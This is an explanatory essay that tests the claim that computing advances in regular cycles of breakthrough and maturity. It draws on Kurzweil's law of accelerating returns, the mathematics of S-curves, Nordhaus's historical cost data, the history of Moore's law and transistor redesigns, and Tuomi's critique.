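# Does progress in computing follow a predictable cycle of breakthrough and maturity?

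## The claim that computing advances in repeating cycles

Computers have become faster and cheaper for more than a century, at a roughly exponential pace for most of that time. A common explanation is that computing advances in cycles. Engineers find a new way to build computing machines and improve it quickly until it runs into its limits. A different way of doing the same job then takes over, and growth starts again. *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), gave this idea its best-known form. Its central claim, the cycle claim, is that successor technologies arrive regularly enough to keep long-run progress exponential. The approaching limits of any one kind of chip are a very good reason to expect computing to slow down if this claim is false, but no reason if it is true.

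### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, so its doubling time is constant. If it starts at P₀ and doubles every D years, it reaches P₀ × 2^(t/D) after t years. Its growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten.

The most famous example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Other versions of the law give shorter doubling times. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) point out in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that a technology that doubles every 18 months improves about a hundredfold in ten years, while one that doubles every year improves more than a thousandfold.

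Individual technologies often seem to follow another path, the S-curve: slow progress at first, then fast progress, then a flattening towards a ceiling, the highest performance the technology can reach. The standard formula is the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, b sets the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time when performance reaches half the ceiling. The curve is symmetrical about that midpoint. Forecasters also use the related but asymmetrical Gompertz curve, which typically starts to bend before the halfway mark, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024).

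The growth rate of a logistic curve is b × (1 − P/K), where b is the initial rate, P is the current level and K is the ceiling. A technology at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its initial rate, but the rate falls to half at 50% of the ceiling and to a tenth at 90%. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies the same equation to the spread of power-generation technologies, which is exponential while a technology is still rare. Data from the early years alone therefore look like an ordinary exponential and provide almost no basis for estimating the ceiling. Even with more data, the ceiling is hard to estimate reliably, and Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard way of fitting these curves.

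### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil used the word "paradigm" for a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking transistors to make computers more powerful. A paradigm, he wrote, "provides exponential growth until the method exhausts its potential". When it nears its natural limit, a paradigm shift, or fundamental change of approach, allows exponential growth to continue. He therefore argued that Moore's law is an S-curve and will end, but that computation as a whole will keep growing. By his count, such shifts had already happened at least four times, as computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. His evidence was a chart of 49 machines from across the twentieth century.

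Kurzweil argued that new paradigms arrive when they are needed because of feedback. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and as computing becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it. He modeled the first effect by assuming that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes both quantities exponential.

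The model supports the cycle claim less than it appears to. It contains no ceilings, S-curves or successor paradigms, so it gives no reason why a replacement should arrive on time. Its result also depends on computing power being strictly proportional to knowledge. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, the same reasoning would give linear growth. Kurzweil inferred the succession of paradigms from the historical record, so the evidence for it has to come from there.

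He also made the stronger claim that the growth rate is itself growing exponentially. By his figures, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The cycle claim requires only a steady doubling time, so it can be true even if growth is not accelerating in this way.

Kurzweil later extended the law to biological evolution and the history of the universe. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that many critics see religious argument in this part of his work. They also point to a much older version from 1904, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later predicted that the pace of technology would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction failed, but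 that counts more against careless extrapolation in general than against the narrower claim about computing.

### Earlier theories of technological change

Innovation researchers had developed most of the parts of this claim before Kurzweil combined them. The economist Giovanni Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, distinguished ordinary progress along an established path from the rarer innovations that open a new one. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes a paradigm as a shared body of knowledge, habits of problem-solving and basic designs, and a trajectory as the gradual development of the opportunities it offers. In 1986 the consultant Richard Foster contributed the S-curve, arguing that research on a young technology yields little while firms are still learning, then much more, then less and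 less as the technology nears physical or design limits. In the same year Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson described long periods of smooth change broken by sudden jumps, some of which build on existing firms' skills while others make those skills worthless.

The nearest forerunner of the cycle claim is probably Ayres (1987), *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, which defined a technology's life cycle as the period from a major breakthrough to the next major barrier. Research is most productive just after the breakthrough and becomes steadily less so as engineers exhaust the possibilities it opened. Ayres thought that technically informed people could in principle foresee many breakthroughs, but he called their exact timing "very difficult to predict". Kurzweil added the claim that the breakthroughs, taken together, produce a smooth and predictable curve.

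Foster's curve also differs from most charts of computing in plotting performance against research effort rather than time. Over time, a technology can flatten simply because people stop working on it. In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) go further and argue that the curve a firm follows depends partly on its own choices. Their example is two electric car start-ups, Better Place and Tesla, which both chose lithium-ion batteries. Better Place rushed to market with existing batteries and a network of swapping stations, and failed in 2013. Tesla spent longer on development and got much further with the same technology.

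### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

The cycle claim has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that each successor technology has a ceiling r times higher than the last and arrives T years after it, and that all of them follow logistic curves of the same steepness b. Add up the performance of every technology in the series:

P(t) = … + K / (1 + e^(−bt)) + rK / (1 + e^(−b(t − T))) + r²K / (1 + e^(−b(t − 2T))) + …

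Adding the curves is a convenience, since for most of the time one technology accounts for nearly all of the total. Now let T years pass. Each curve has reached the point on its path where the previous curve stood T years earlier, only r times higher. The whole sum has therefore multiplied by r:

P(t + T) = r × P(t)

This is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, which is what exponential growth means. To find the doubling time, count the doublings in a factor of r. There are ln r / ln 2 of them, and they take T years, so

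doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln r

If each successor raises the ceiling a hundredfold (r = 100, or about 6.6 doublings) and successors arrive every 13.3 years, the long-run doubling time is two years, the pace of Moore's law.

The line is not perfectly straight between arrivals. If each technology in this example doubles every year while it is young, the overall doubling time lengthens to about five and a half years in the lull before a successor takes hold, then shortens to about 1.2 years. But each cycle multiplies performance by a hundred, and performance stays within a band around the trend whose top is 2.6 times its bottom. On a chart covering a century, this looks like a straight line with a slight wobble.

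The formula implies that a young technology that starts far behind must improve faster than the long-run trend to catch up. It also implies that a trend line is not enough to identify the underlying cycle, since a tenfold rise in the ceiling every 6.6 years gives the same two-year doubling time as a thousandfold rise every 20 years.

If one successor in the example comes six years late, its interval lasts 19.3 years and the doubling time over that interval rises to 2.9 years. Later successors may restore the old pace of growth, but performance would stay at one eighth of the old trend, because six years of missed growth are three doublings. To make up the loss, the late technology would need a ceiling about 800 times higher than the last one, instead of 100 times.

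The sum describes technologies that replace one another, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Other improvements work together, and their effects multiply. Kurzweil's example was a better circuit design combined with pipelining, in which a processor works on several instructions at once at different stages. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analysed this case by multiplying a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. They proved that the product grows exponentially up to the first midpoint and levels off after the last. In between, by their approximation, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet matured, so growth slows as components mature and eventually stops unless new ones are added.

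A cascade of S-curves also does not have to add up to an exponential. Theodore Modis, whose work the review *Forecasting* (2020) covers, showed that a large S-curve can also break down into a cascade of smaller ones. In the terms used above, r shrinks or T lengthens from one successor to the next, and the whole series levels off towards its own ceiling. The two kinds of cascade look much alike for the first few steps. Particle accelerators have gone through a similar series. Their energy has risen mainly through a succession of new kinds of machine, with refinement of existing machines playing a smaller part, according to *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018).

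### Four tests for each case

The derivation rests on assumptions that history can contradict, and they yield four questions to put to any case.

1. Did the old technology flatten? If it was still improving at full speed when people dropped it, no ceiling forced the change. A flat stretch is not proof of a ceiling either. Sood and colleagues list several explanations for why old technologies slow down, and one of them is plain abandonment.

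2. Did a successor arrive in time? A working prototype is not enough. The new technology has to beat the old one in actual use, and early enough that the doubling time over the interval does not stretch as it does in the example of the six-year delay.

3. Did the long-run trend hold? This means comparing the doubling time before the change with the doubling time after it, and the answer can depend on the measure. Kurzweil preferred price-performance, computing speed per unit of money after inflation, because it captures improvements at every level from the transistor to the design of the whole computer. Transistor counts or processor speeds may tell a different story over the same years.

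4. Were the intervals regular? A forecaster needs a value for T, and a history of successors that turned up at odd times does not provide one. Economists met this problem with "long waves", the swings in growth of roughly 50 to 55 years that some of them see in the record since about 1780. Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, accepted that the waves are fairly visible in retrospect but thought it doubtful that they form a true cycle.

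A case can pass the first three tests but fail the test of regularity. A replacement would then have arrived each time one was needed, but not on a schedule that would let anyone predict the next one.

Four other accounts compete with the cycle claim, and each fits part of the record. The first is that progress is smoothly exponential. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) takes this view and treats S-curves as descriptions of short, noisy segments that do not hold up over the long term. The second is Sood and colleagues' "Step And Wait" model, in which performance stays flat for irregular periods and then rises by irregular amounts. The third, which Kurzweil attributed to Randy Isaac of IBM and rejected, is that Moore's law is a set of "industry expectations and goals" that come true because firms invest to meet them. The fourth is that exponential progress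 requires increasing effort and ends when research spending can no longer grow fast enough to offset the falling return on each dollar.

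## Calculating machines before the microchip, 1890 to 1965

The sequence of technologies behind the cycle claim began with the United States census of 1890 and was nearly complete by 1965, when Gordon Moore published his forecast for chips. In those 75 years engineers built calculating machines on five different technologies. On Kurzweil's chart the machines form one smooth, steepening curve. The economist William Nordhaus studied 253 devices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) and instead found very little progress up to the Second World War, followed by a sudden takeoff.

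### The five technologies

Herman Hollerith developed his electromechanical tabulator in the late 1880s, and its first major use was the 1890 census. An operator pressed a set of spring-loaded pins onto a punched card. Wherever the card had a hole, a pin passed through it into a cup of mercury, closing an electric circuit that advanced a counter by one. The machine could not subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test in 1889 it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. It could not go much faster because a person had to feed in each card and wheels had to turn.

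In a relay, an electromagnet pulls a metal arm, which closes a pair of contacts and lets current through. Since one relay can drive another, engineers could wire relays into circuits that do arithmetic and store numbers. But the arm has mass and takes thousandths of a second to move, and the contacts wear and collect dirt.

In a vacuum tube, only electrons move. A heated electrode gives them off inside an evacuated bulb, a positive electrode attracts them, and a small voltage on a wire grid between the electrodes blocks or releases the flow. Switching takes roughly a millionth of a second. But a typical tube uses several watts just to keep the first electrode hot, and that electrode eventually fails.

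A transistor controls a current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, so it needs neither a heater nor a vacuum. Bell Labs made the first one in 1947, and computer builders adopted them between 1953 and 1956. Assembly was the main limit because workers had to make, test and solder each transistor separately, and a machine with 100,000 transistors had several hundred thousand joints that could fail. The integrated circuit removed most of that work. Jack Kilby in 1958 and Robert Noyce in 1959 designed circuits with all their components in one piece of semiconductor, and Noyce's version included the connections between them.

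### Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil's chart shows how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, after inflation, for each of his 49 well-known calculators and computers. Because the doubling time he reported kept shrinking, the points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and he fitted them with this formula:

speed per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The first term of the exponent itself grows exponentially, by a factor of 3.4 per century. Differentiating the formula gives a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.8 in 1966 and 1.2 in 2001. The curve rises about 19,000-fold between 1910 and 1950.

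The formula has no term for any particular technology, so its curve stays smooth through the changes from relays to tubes and from tubes to transistors. It therefore cannot show whether progress stalled before a successor arrived. Only data on individual machines can show that, and Kurzweil had on average one machine for every two years of the century.

### Nordhaus's cost of a standard computation

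Nordhaus wanted a unit that would cover both a clerk with a pencil and a modern computer. He set the speed of manual calculation at one, which is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For machines up to about 1944 he relied on the time they took to add. For later ones he used formulas that also take in multiplication, memory and the length of the numbers, and for recent computers he used standard test programs. One of the formulas comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

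computer power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The top line estimates how much information one operation handles, with word length and memory measured in bits. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

He then worked out what each machine cost to run. He assumed 10% real interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, so the hourly cost of the hardware is 0.2 × price ÷ 2,000, or one ten-thousandth of its price. To this he added estimates of operating costs. The medians for each period, in 2006 dollars, look like this:

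| Period | Speed (manual = 1) | Cost per million units of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–39 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940–49 | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | $0.76 |
| 1960–69 | 2.9 million | $0.034 |

(The published table gives $76 for the 1950s, but the growth rates printed beside it imply 76 cents.)

Computing speed increased almost a hundredfold in the 1940s, while the cost of computing fell by a factor of less than four. The first electronic machines were very fast but very expensive, and the large savings came a decade later.

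Nordhaus also fitted a trend to the cost of computation, allowing its slope to change every ten years from 1945. In continuously compounded terms, cost fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, though the margin of error includes zero. It then fell by 45% a year from 1945 to 1955 and by 43% a year from 1955 to 1965. Cost therefore halved about every year and a half after the war, while halving at the pre-war rate would take more than a century. When he estimated the date of the break from the data, the best fit was 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

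Nordhaus also changes his measure of performance around 1944, which could in principle explain the break, but his other evidence suggests that it doesn't. Computer power in his index grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed between 1900 and 1978, so addition speed alone gives much the same picture. The median number of machine cycles per second, which depends on no formula, rose from 0.75 in 1900–39 to 25,000 in the 1940s. He also had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. Moravec's formula then put the machine at 470 billion times manual speed, close to the 410 billion in the chained index despite the many changes of measure.

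### Why the two curves disagree

Kurzweil's three-year doubling time is an average for 1910 to 1950, which combines 35 slow years with the start of the postwar boom. This explains part of the difference from Nordhaus's estimates, but not most of it, because Nordhaus's rates still give an average doubling time of about 11 years over the same period.

The treatment of wages probably matters more. A million units of computation by hand take a million seconds, or 278 hours, which is the labour cost Nordhaus lists for manual work. The median machine of 1900–39 would need about 16 hours for the same job, at a total cost equal to 31 hours of wages. If a clerk sat at the machine throughout, the clerk's wages made up roughly half the cost. Kurzweil's measure is speed divided by the price of the machine, and it leaves out the operator's wages. A cut in the price of an adding machine therefore improves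 Kurzweil's measure in full proportion, but lowers Nordhaus's cost by a smaller proportion because the wages are unchanged. Kurzweil's measure suits questions about hardware, while Nordhaus's suits questions about what a business paid for its calculations.

The choice of machines matters as well. Kurzweil picked famous ones, and people tend to remember a machine because it was ahead of its time. In steve.blog's *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024), the investor Steve Jurvetson extends the chart to the present and acknowledges "thousands of invisible dots below the line". A chart of the best machines is a fair way to follow the frontier, but a line through record-holders always rises. If no machine sets a record for 15 years, the chart has a gap, and readers see a continuous slope across it. Nordhaus, by contrast, used every device for which he could find a price and a speed.

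Some machines are also hard to assign to a single technology. Kurzweil gives "Turing's relay-based 'Robinson' machine" as his example of the relay era and credits it with breaking Enigma. But the Heath Robinson machine was used against a different German cipher, Lorenz, and contained vacuum tubes as well as relays.

There is little reliable prewar evidence on either side. Nordhaus and an assistant collected performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered the speed and price data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine differed by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size at one end of a 45-year period would change the annual rate by about 2.4 percentage points. That is large compared with 0.6%, but a three-year doubling time requires 23% a year, so errors in the data on individual machines cannot explain the difference by themselves.

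A third set of figures falls between the two. In 2006, Koh and Magee assembled long series for storing, transmitting and processing information, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, recording only the best performance at each date. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) examined a later extension of their data on speed per dollar, which rises by a factor of about 250 in 48 years before the 1940s, a doubling time of six years. The same review calls prewar growth "ambiguous and small", and notes that an earlier version of Nordhaus's study had price-performance getting worse over those decades. Much of the data in both series comes from Moravec's list of machines, which is also among the sources for *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart. Because these curves share data, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, and their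 disagreement before 1940 comes mostly from choices about what to count.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, formally tested six of Koh and Magee's series, five of which reach back into the nineteenth century, and could reject a constant growth rate in every one. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well as a single curve with a steadily shrinking doubling time, and Kurzweil's formula fitted slightly less well. The results therefore don't show whether growth sped up gradually or all at once. Nagy and colleagues did not interpret the breaks as technological revolutions, and they pointed out that a model with one break gives no reason to assume there won't be another.

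The difference matters less after 1945. On Nordhaus's rates, the cost of computation fell about 6,400-fold between 1945 and 1965, before Moore's law was known. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, counts seven orders of magnitude of progress before Moore's forecast and sees the forecast as the continuation of a 50-year trend. If Nordhaus is right about the prewar years, the trend may not have been that long. But both sets of figures count against the theory that rapid progress came from an industry working to meet a published target, at least as an explanation of how it started.

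### Did each technology flatten before the next arrived?

The clearest plateau of the period was in mechanical and electromechanical calculators. Before the war, the best of them were between ten and 100 times as fast as a person working by hand, and Nordhaus puts the gain in general capability from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten. Cumulative production of calculating machines rose from about 8,200 in 1900 to 910,000 in 1920, which gave manufacturers good reason to improve them, so neglect does not explain the plateau. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion still beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

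The electronic successor to mechanical calculators arrived late. The vacuum tube dated from 1906, and by 1918 British physicists had built a pair of tubes that could hold one of two states, the basic element of an electronic memory. Calculator makers still used wheels and levers for another quarter of a century. Demand changed during the Second World War, when the US Army needed artillery firing tables, British codebreakers needed speed, and both were willing to pay for machines that no business would have ordered. Jurvetson argues in *transcending moores law* (steve.blog, 2009) that the pace of innovation does not depend on the economy, and that the Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to it. But the break Nordhaus finds in 1944 suggests that the second war made a very large difference. A long flat period followed by a jump is closer to the "Step And Wait" pattern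 of Sood and colleagues than to a smooth handover from one technology to the next.

Relays are a different case, because they never had time to flatten. In Nordhaus's data relay machines run only from 1939 to 1944, and tube machines begin in 1942. The Harvard Mark I, which IBM delivered to the university in 1944, combined relays with rotating shafts and clutches. It needed about 0.3 seconds for an addition and six seconds for a multiplication. ENIAC, the Army's electronic computer, ran about 5,000 additions or 360 multiplications a second. In Moravec's mix of seven additions to one multiplication, the average operation took about one second on the Mark I and half a thousandth of a second on ENIAC, a ratio of roughly 2,000. (The Mark I worked with longer numbers, 23 digits against ten, so the gap in computing power is somewhat smaller.)

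The Army signed the contract for ENIAC in 1943, before the Mark I had reached Harvard. ENIAC's engineers chose electronics because they had calculated that a relay's metal arm could never switch as fast as a stream of electrons, not because progress in relay computers had slowed. Hardly any relay computers existed yet, and the technology was still far from mature.

In a talk on Edge, an online magazine, Kurzweil said that engineers made vacuum tubes smaller and smaller until they "couldn't keep the vacuum any more", at which point computing switched to transistors, already in use in radios and other small markets. He had given much the same account at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) to illustrate the S-curve. He is right that transistors were used in small markets first, since hearing aids and portable radios had them before most computers did. But his claim about size fits the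 record poorly. The first transistor was made in 1947, four years before the first commercial American tube computer, and tubes were still shrinking after transistors had entered computers. In 1959 the electronics company RCA introduced the nuvistor, a metal and ceramic tube about the size of a thimble.

Heat was the bigger problem. ENIAC had about 18,000 tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts, or about eight watts per tube. TRADIC, a computer that Bell Labs built for the US Air Force in 1954, had about 700 transistors and drew less than 100 watts, or around a seventh of a watt per transistor. More tubes also meant more failures. If a tube lasts 10,000 hours on average, a machine with 18,000 of them can expect a failure about every 33 minutes. ENIAC's engineers reduced this to roughly one failure every two days by running the tubes far below their rated limits, but every extra tube still increased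 the failure rate. A computer with ten times as many tubes would have needed ten times the power and failed ten times as often.

The first transistors, like vacuum tubes, were unreliable. In 1955, an experimental transistor computer at the University of Manchester ran for only about an hour and a half between errors. Transistors used less power than tubes from the beginning and became more reliable than tubes over the following years. By the end of 1959 IBM was delivering the 7090, a transistor version of its tube-based 709 that ran about six times as fast.

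Tubes did face a limit, but it was more on the size and running cost of whole machines than on the size of a tube. Progress had not slowed much when transistors replaced them. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell 45% a year in the decade when tubes dominated and 43% a year in the decade when transistors displaced them. Of all the changes before 1965, this one fits the cycle claim best, because the old technology had a foreseeable limit, its replacement was ready, and costs kept falling at almost the same rate.

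Progress in computers built from discrete, or separately made, transistors had not leveled off by 1965. The fastest computer in the world, the CDC 6600, used them, and so did the machine that surpassed it in 1969. Integrated circuits first caught on in missiles and spacecraft, where small size and low weight justified a high price. Their advantage was that their manufacturing cost fell much faster than the cost of soldering could.

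### How regular were the intervals?

The first machine of each kind in Nordhaus's data dates from 1902 for electromechanical calculators, 1939 for relays, 1942 for tubes, 1956 for transistors and 1971 for the microprocessor, leaving gaps of 37, 3, 14 and 15 years. Uneven gaps can still produce steady growth if the technologies that take longer to arrive have higher performance limits. To keep a constant doubling time of two years, a technology that arrives after 37 years would need a limit about 370,000 times higher than its predecessor's, while one that arrives after three years would need less than a threefold gain. Instead, relays arrived after 37 years and were a modest improvement on the best electromechanical machines, while tubes arrived three years later and were about a thousand times faster than relays.

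The last two gaps are nearly equal, but this depends on what counts as a new technology. Nordhaus's list goes straight from the transistor to the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip. Kurzweil's fifth paradigm is instead the integrated circuit, which reached computers in the 1960s, and using it shrinks the final gap to less than ten years. Integrated circuits and microprocessors both use transistors as switches, so a list of only new kinds of switch would have no entry after the 1950s. Nordhaus attributes the gains of the three decades before 2006 to improvements in a single underlying technology. Those decades include 1985 to 1995, when by his estimate cost fell even faster than just after the war.

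## Transistors per chip, 1965 to 2026

The number of transistors on one chip has grown from a few dozen in 1965 to more than 100 billion, and no other switch has replaced the transistor. Either a single technology has grown exponentially for 60 years without nearing its limit, or the chip has gone through smaller cycles of breakthrough and maturity.

### Moore's argument about the cheapest chip

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, based his forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) on the cost of making chips. A simple chip cost about the same to make and package however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But each added component also raised the chance of a defect, which could ruin the chip. At any given time, some number of components per chip therefore gave the lowest cost per component.

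A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a chip costs C to make, holds n components and works with probability e^(−n/m), where a higher m means a cleaner factory. The cost of each component in a working chip is then

cost per component = C × e^(n/m) / n

The cost per component is lowest when n = m, where it equals about 2.7 × C / m. If engineers halve the defect rate, m doubles. The chip with the lowest cost per component then holds twice as many components, and each one costs half as much.

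In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components, up from about 10 in 1962. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. It had roughly doubled every year, although his trend line passed through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Extending the line to 1975 gave 65,000 components per chip, or 16 doublings from a single transistor in 1959.

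Moore also checked that 65,000 components would fit on a chip. Engineers could already place them at a density of 250,000 per square inch, so they would take up only about a quarter of a square inch, and existing printing methods could produce them. He saw no fundamental barrier to reducing defects either, writing that "only the engineering effort is needed." He expected ten years of exponential growth from a method that manufacturers already had.

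### Why the doubling time became two years

Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that the most complex chips had stayed close to his line. He attributed the growth in their complexity since 1959 to three sources.

| Source of growth | Gain, 1959–75 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20× | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32× | 5.0 |
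| "Circuit and device cleverness" | 100× | 6.6 |
| All three multiplied | about 64,000× | 16.0 |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean better layouts, which devoted less of the chip's surface to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components. This source of growth had contributed the most but was nearly exhausted. The newest memory chips, which passed packets of charge along a row of electrodes, needed no electrical contacts inside the array and were already close to the densest practical arrangement. Moore expected at most another fourfold gain from better layouts.

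Without cleverness, the other two sources would have produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the 1970s. People now call this slower pace Moore's law. The trend slowed because one source of growth matured and nothing of equal size replaced it. Ge and colleagues' model of multiplied S-curves behaves in the same way.

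Mollick (2006) attributes most of the later growth to the same three sources. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) measured them with data on 790 processors. In the 25 years after Intel introduced its 80386 processor in 1985, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold, but the number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold, doubling about every 1.8 years. Larger chips account for part of the difference, since the 80386 covered 103 square millimetres and later Intel chips covered up to 296.

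Denser layouts account for the rest. Relative to the smallest feature that manufacturers could print, the average transistor took up a quarter as much space in 2005 as in 1985. Processors had gained more layers of wiring and larger caches, which are blocks of fast memory with tightly packed transistors. After 2005, density measured this way fell by about half. Danowitz and colleagues suspected stricter layout rules, sturdier circuits and a shrinking share of cache, but they could not determine the cause from their data.

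### Changes in the transistor itself

Over the same decades engineers redesigned the transistor several times, usually because the old design wasted too much power.

The first integrated circuits used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. These transistors need a steady control current and wide barriers between them. In a metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, a layer of insulating oxide separates an electrode called the gate from the silicon below. A voltage on the gate opens a channel for current through the silicon. MOS transistors were slower at first, and contamination made the early ones unstable. But they needed fewer manufacturing steps and no separate barriers, so more of them fitted on a chip. By the early 1970s, memory chips and the first microprocessors used MOS transistors.

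Early MOS microprocessors used transistors of only one polarity, and their circuits drew current even when nothing was switching. Complementary MOS, or CMOS, pairs transistors of opposite polarity (n-type and p-type) so that one is always off, and current flows mainly during a switch. Engineers at Fairchild invented CMOS in 1963, but it took more space and more manufacturing steps, so most microprocessor makers adopted it only in the 1980s, when chips held so many transistors that the wasted power had become a serious problem.

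The next obstacle was the gate's insulating layer, which had become thinner with each generation. By the early 2000s it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling straight through it. The gate's hold on the channel depends on its capacitance per unit area, which is

C = k × ε₀ / t

where t is the thickness of the layer, ε₀ is a constant of nature and k is a property of the material. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9, while insulators based on hafnium have a k of around 20. A hafnium layer can therefore be about five times as thick and still give the gate the same control, and tunnelling falls exponentially with thickness. Intel began selling chips with this "high-k" insulator in 2007.

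Then the channel became so short that the drain's electric field could keep it partly open, and transistors leaked when switched off. The FinFET raises the channel into a thin vertical fin, and the gate wraps around three of its sides. Intel sold its first FinFET chips in 2012. Fins can stand only so tall and so close together before they interfere with one another, and the industry has reached that limit, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to the plans of the Belgian research centre imec. Nanosheet transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Samsung started producing them in 2022, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, followed in 2025.

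The next design imec expects is the complementary FET (CFET), which stacks one transistor of a CMOS pair on top of the other, mainly to save area. Intel has reported that its experimental CFETs shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50%. Until CFETs are ready for mass production, imec plans to extend nanosheets with a variant called the forksheet, according to its *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*. In a forksheet, an insulating wall lets transistors sit closer together.

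### Are these small cycles within one technology?

Transistor development has followed a cycle of breakthrough and maturity in some respects. The clearest example is the gate insulator, which stopped getting thinner at 1.2 nanometres. A replacement material reached the market a few years later.

The successors also arrived in time because engineers had often invented them decades earlier, a factor missing from Kurzweil's feedback model. About 20 years passed between the invention of CMOS and its general use in microprocessors. In 1988, a Toshiba team demonstrated a transistor whose gate surrounded its channel, some 34 years before Samsung sold one. Manufacturers could keep cheaper designs until they stopped working, then choose from known alternatives. This makes a timely successor more likely, provided that the stock of alternatives doesn't run out.

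Most of the growth in transistor counts, however, came from finer printing, while the new transistor designs kept the smaller devices from leaking too much to be useful. TSMC's first nanosheet generation packs only about 15% more transistors into a given area than the FinFET generation before it. Doubling every two years would require a 32-fold gain over the ten years between Intel's first FinFETs and Samsung's first nanosheets. The redesigns are therefore parts of one system whose gains multiply, rather than a series of replacements.

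They also came at irregular intervals. If MOS arrived around 1970 and CMOS around 1985, the first gap was 15 years. High-k insulators followed 22 years later in 2007, FinFETs five years after that in 2012, and nanosheets after another ten years in 2022, so someone who knew the first three dates could not have predicted the last two.

### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

All of this assumes that there was a steady trend to explain, which the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi denied. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he argued that the law had never been valid and had survived because people kept changing what it meant. In 1965 it described the chip with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 the most complex chip on sale. Later writers applied it to processor speed, computing power and the price of computing power, usually with a doubling time of 18 months that Moore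 had never proposed. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others.

Tuomi also found a weakness in Moore's 1975 data. The newest chip on Moore's curve was an unusual 16,384-bit memory chip that Intel soon stopped making. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, but he assumed about 64,000 when he divided the growth into three sources. This error matters less than Tuomi suggests. With 32,000 components, the contribution from cleverness falls from 100-fold to 50-fold, and the number of doublings since 1959 falls from 16 to 15.

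His strongest evidence is the transistor counts of Intel's processors, which doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families of the 1990s. A count that doubles every 22 months grows about 44-fold in ten years, compared with less than fivefold at 54 months.

Kurzweil replied in 2003 that growth with a disputed doubling time is still exponential, and that Tuomi's own figures showed it. Over the long run the data support him. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every two years on average. But Tuomi was right that a doubling time that varies between 22 and 54 months is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

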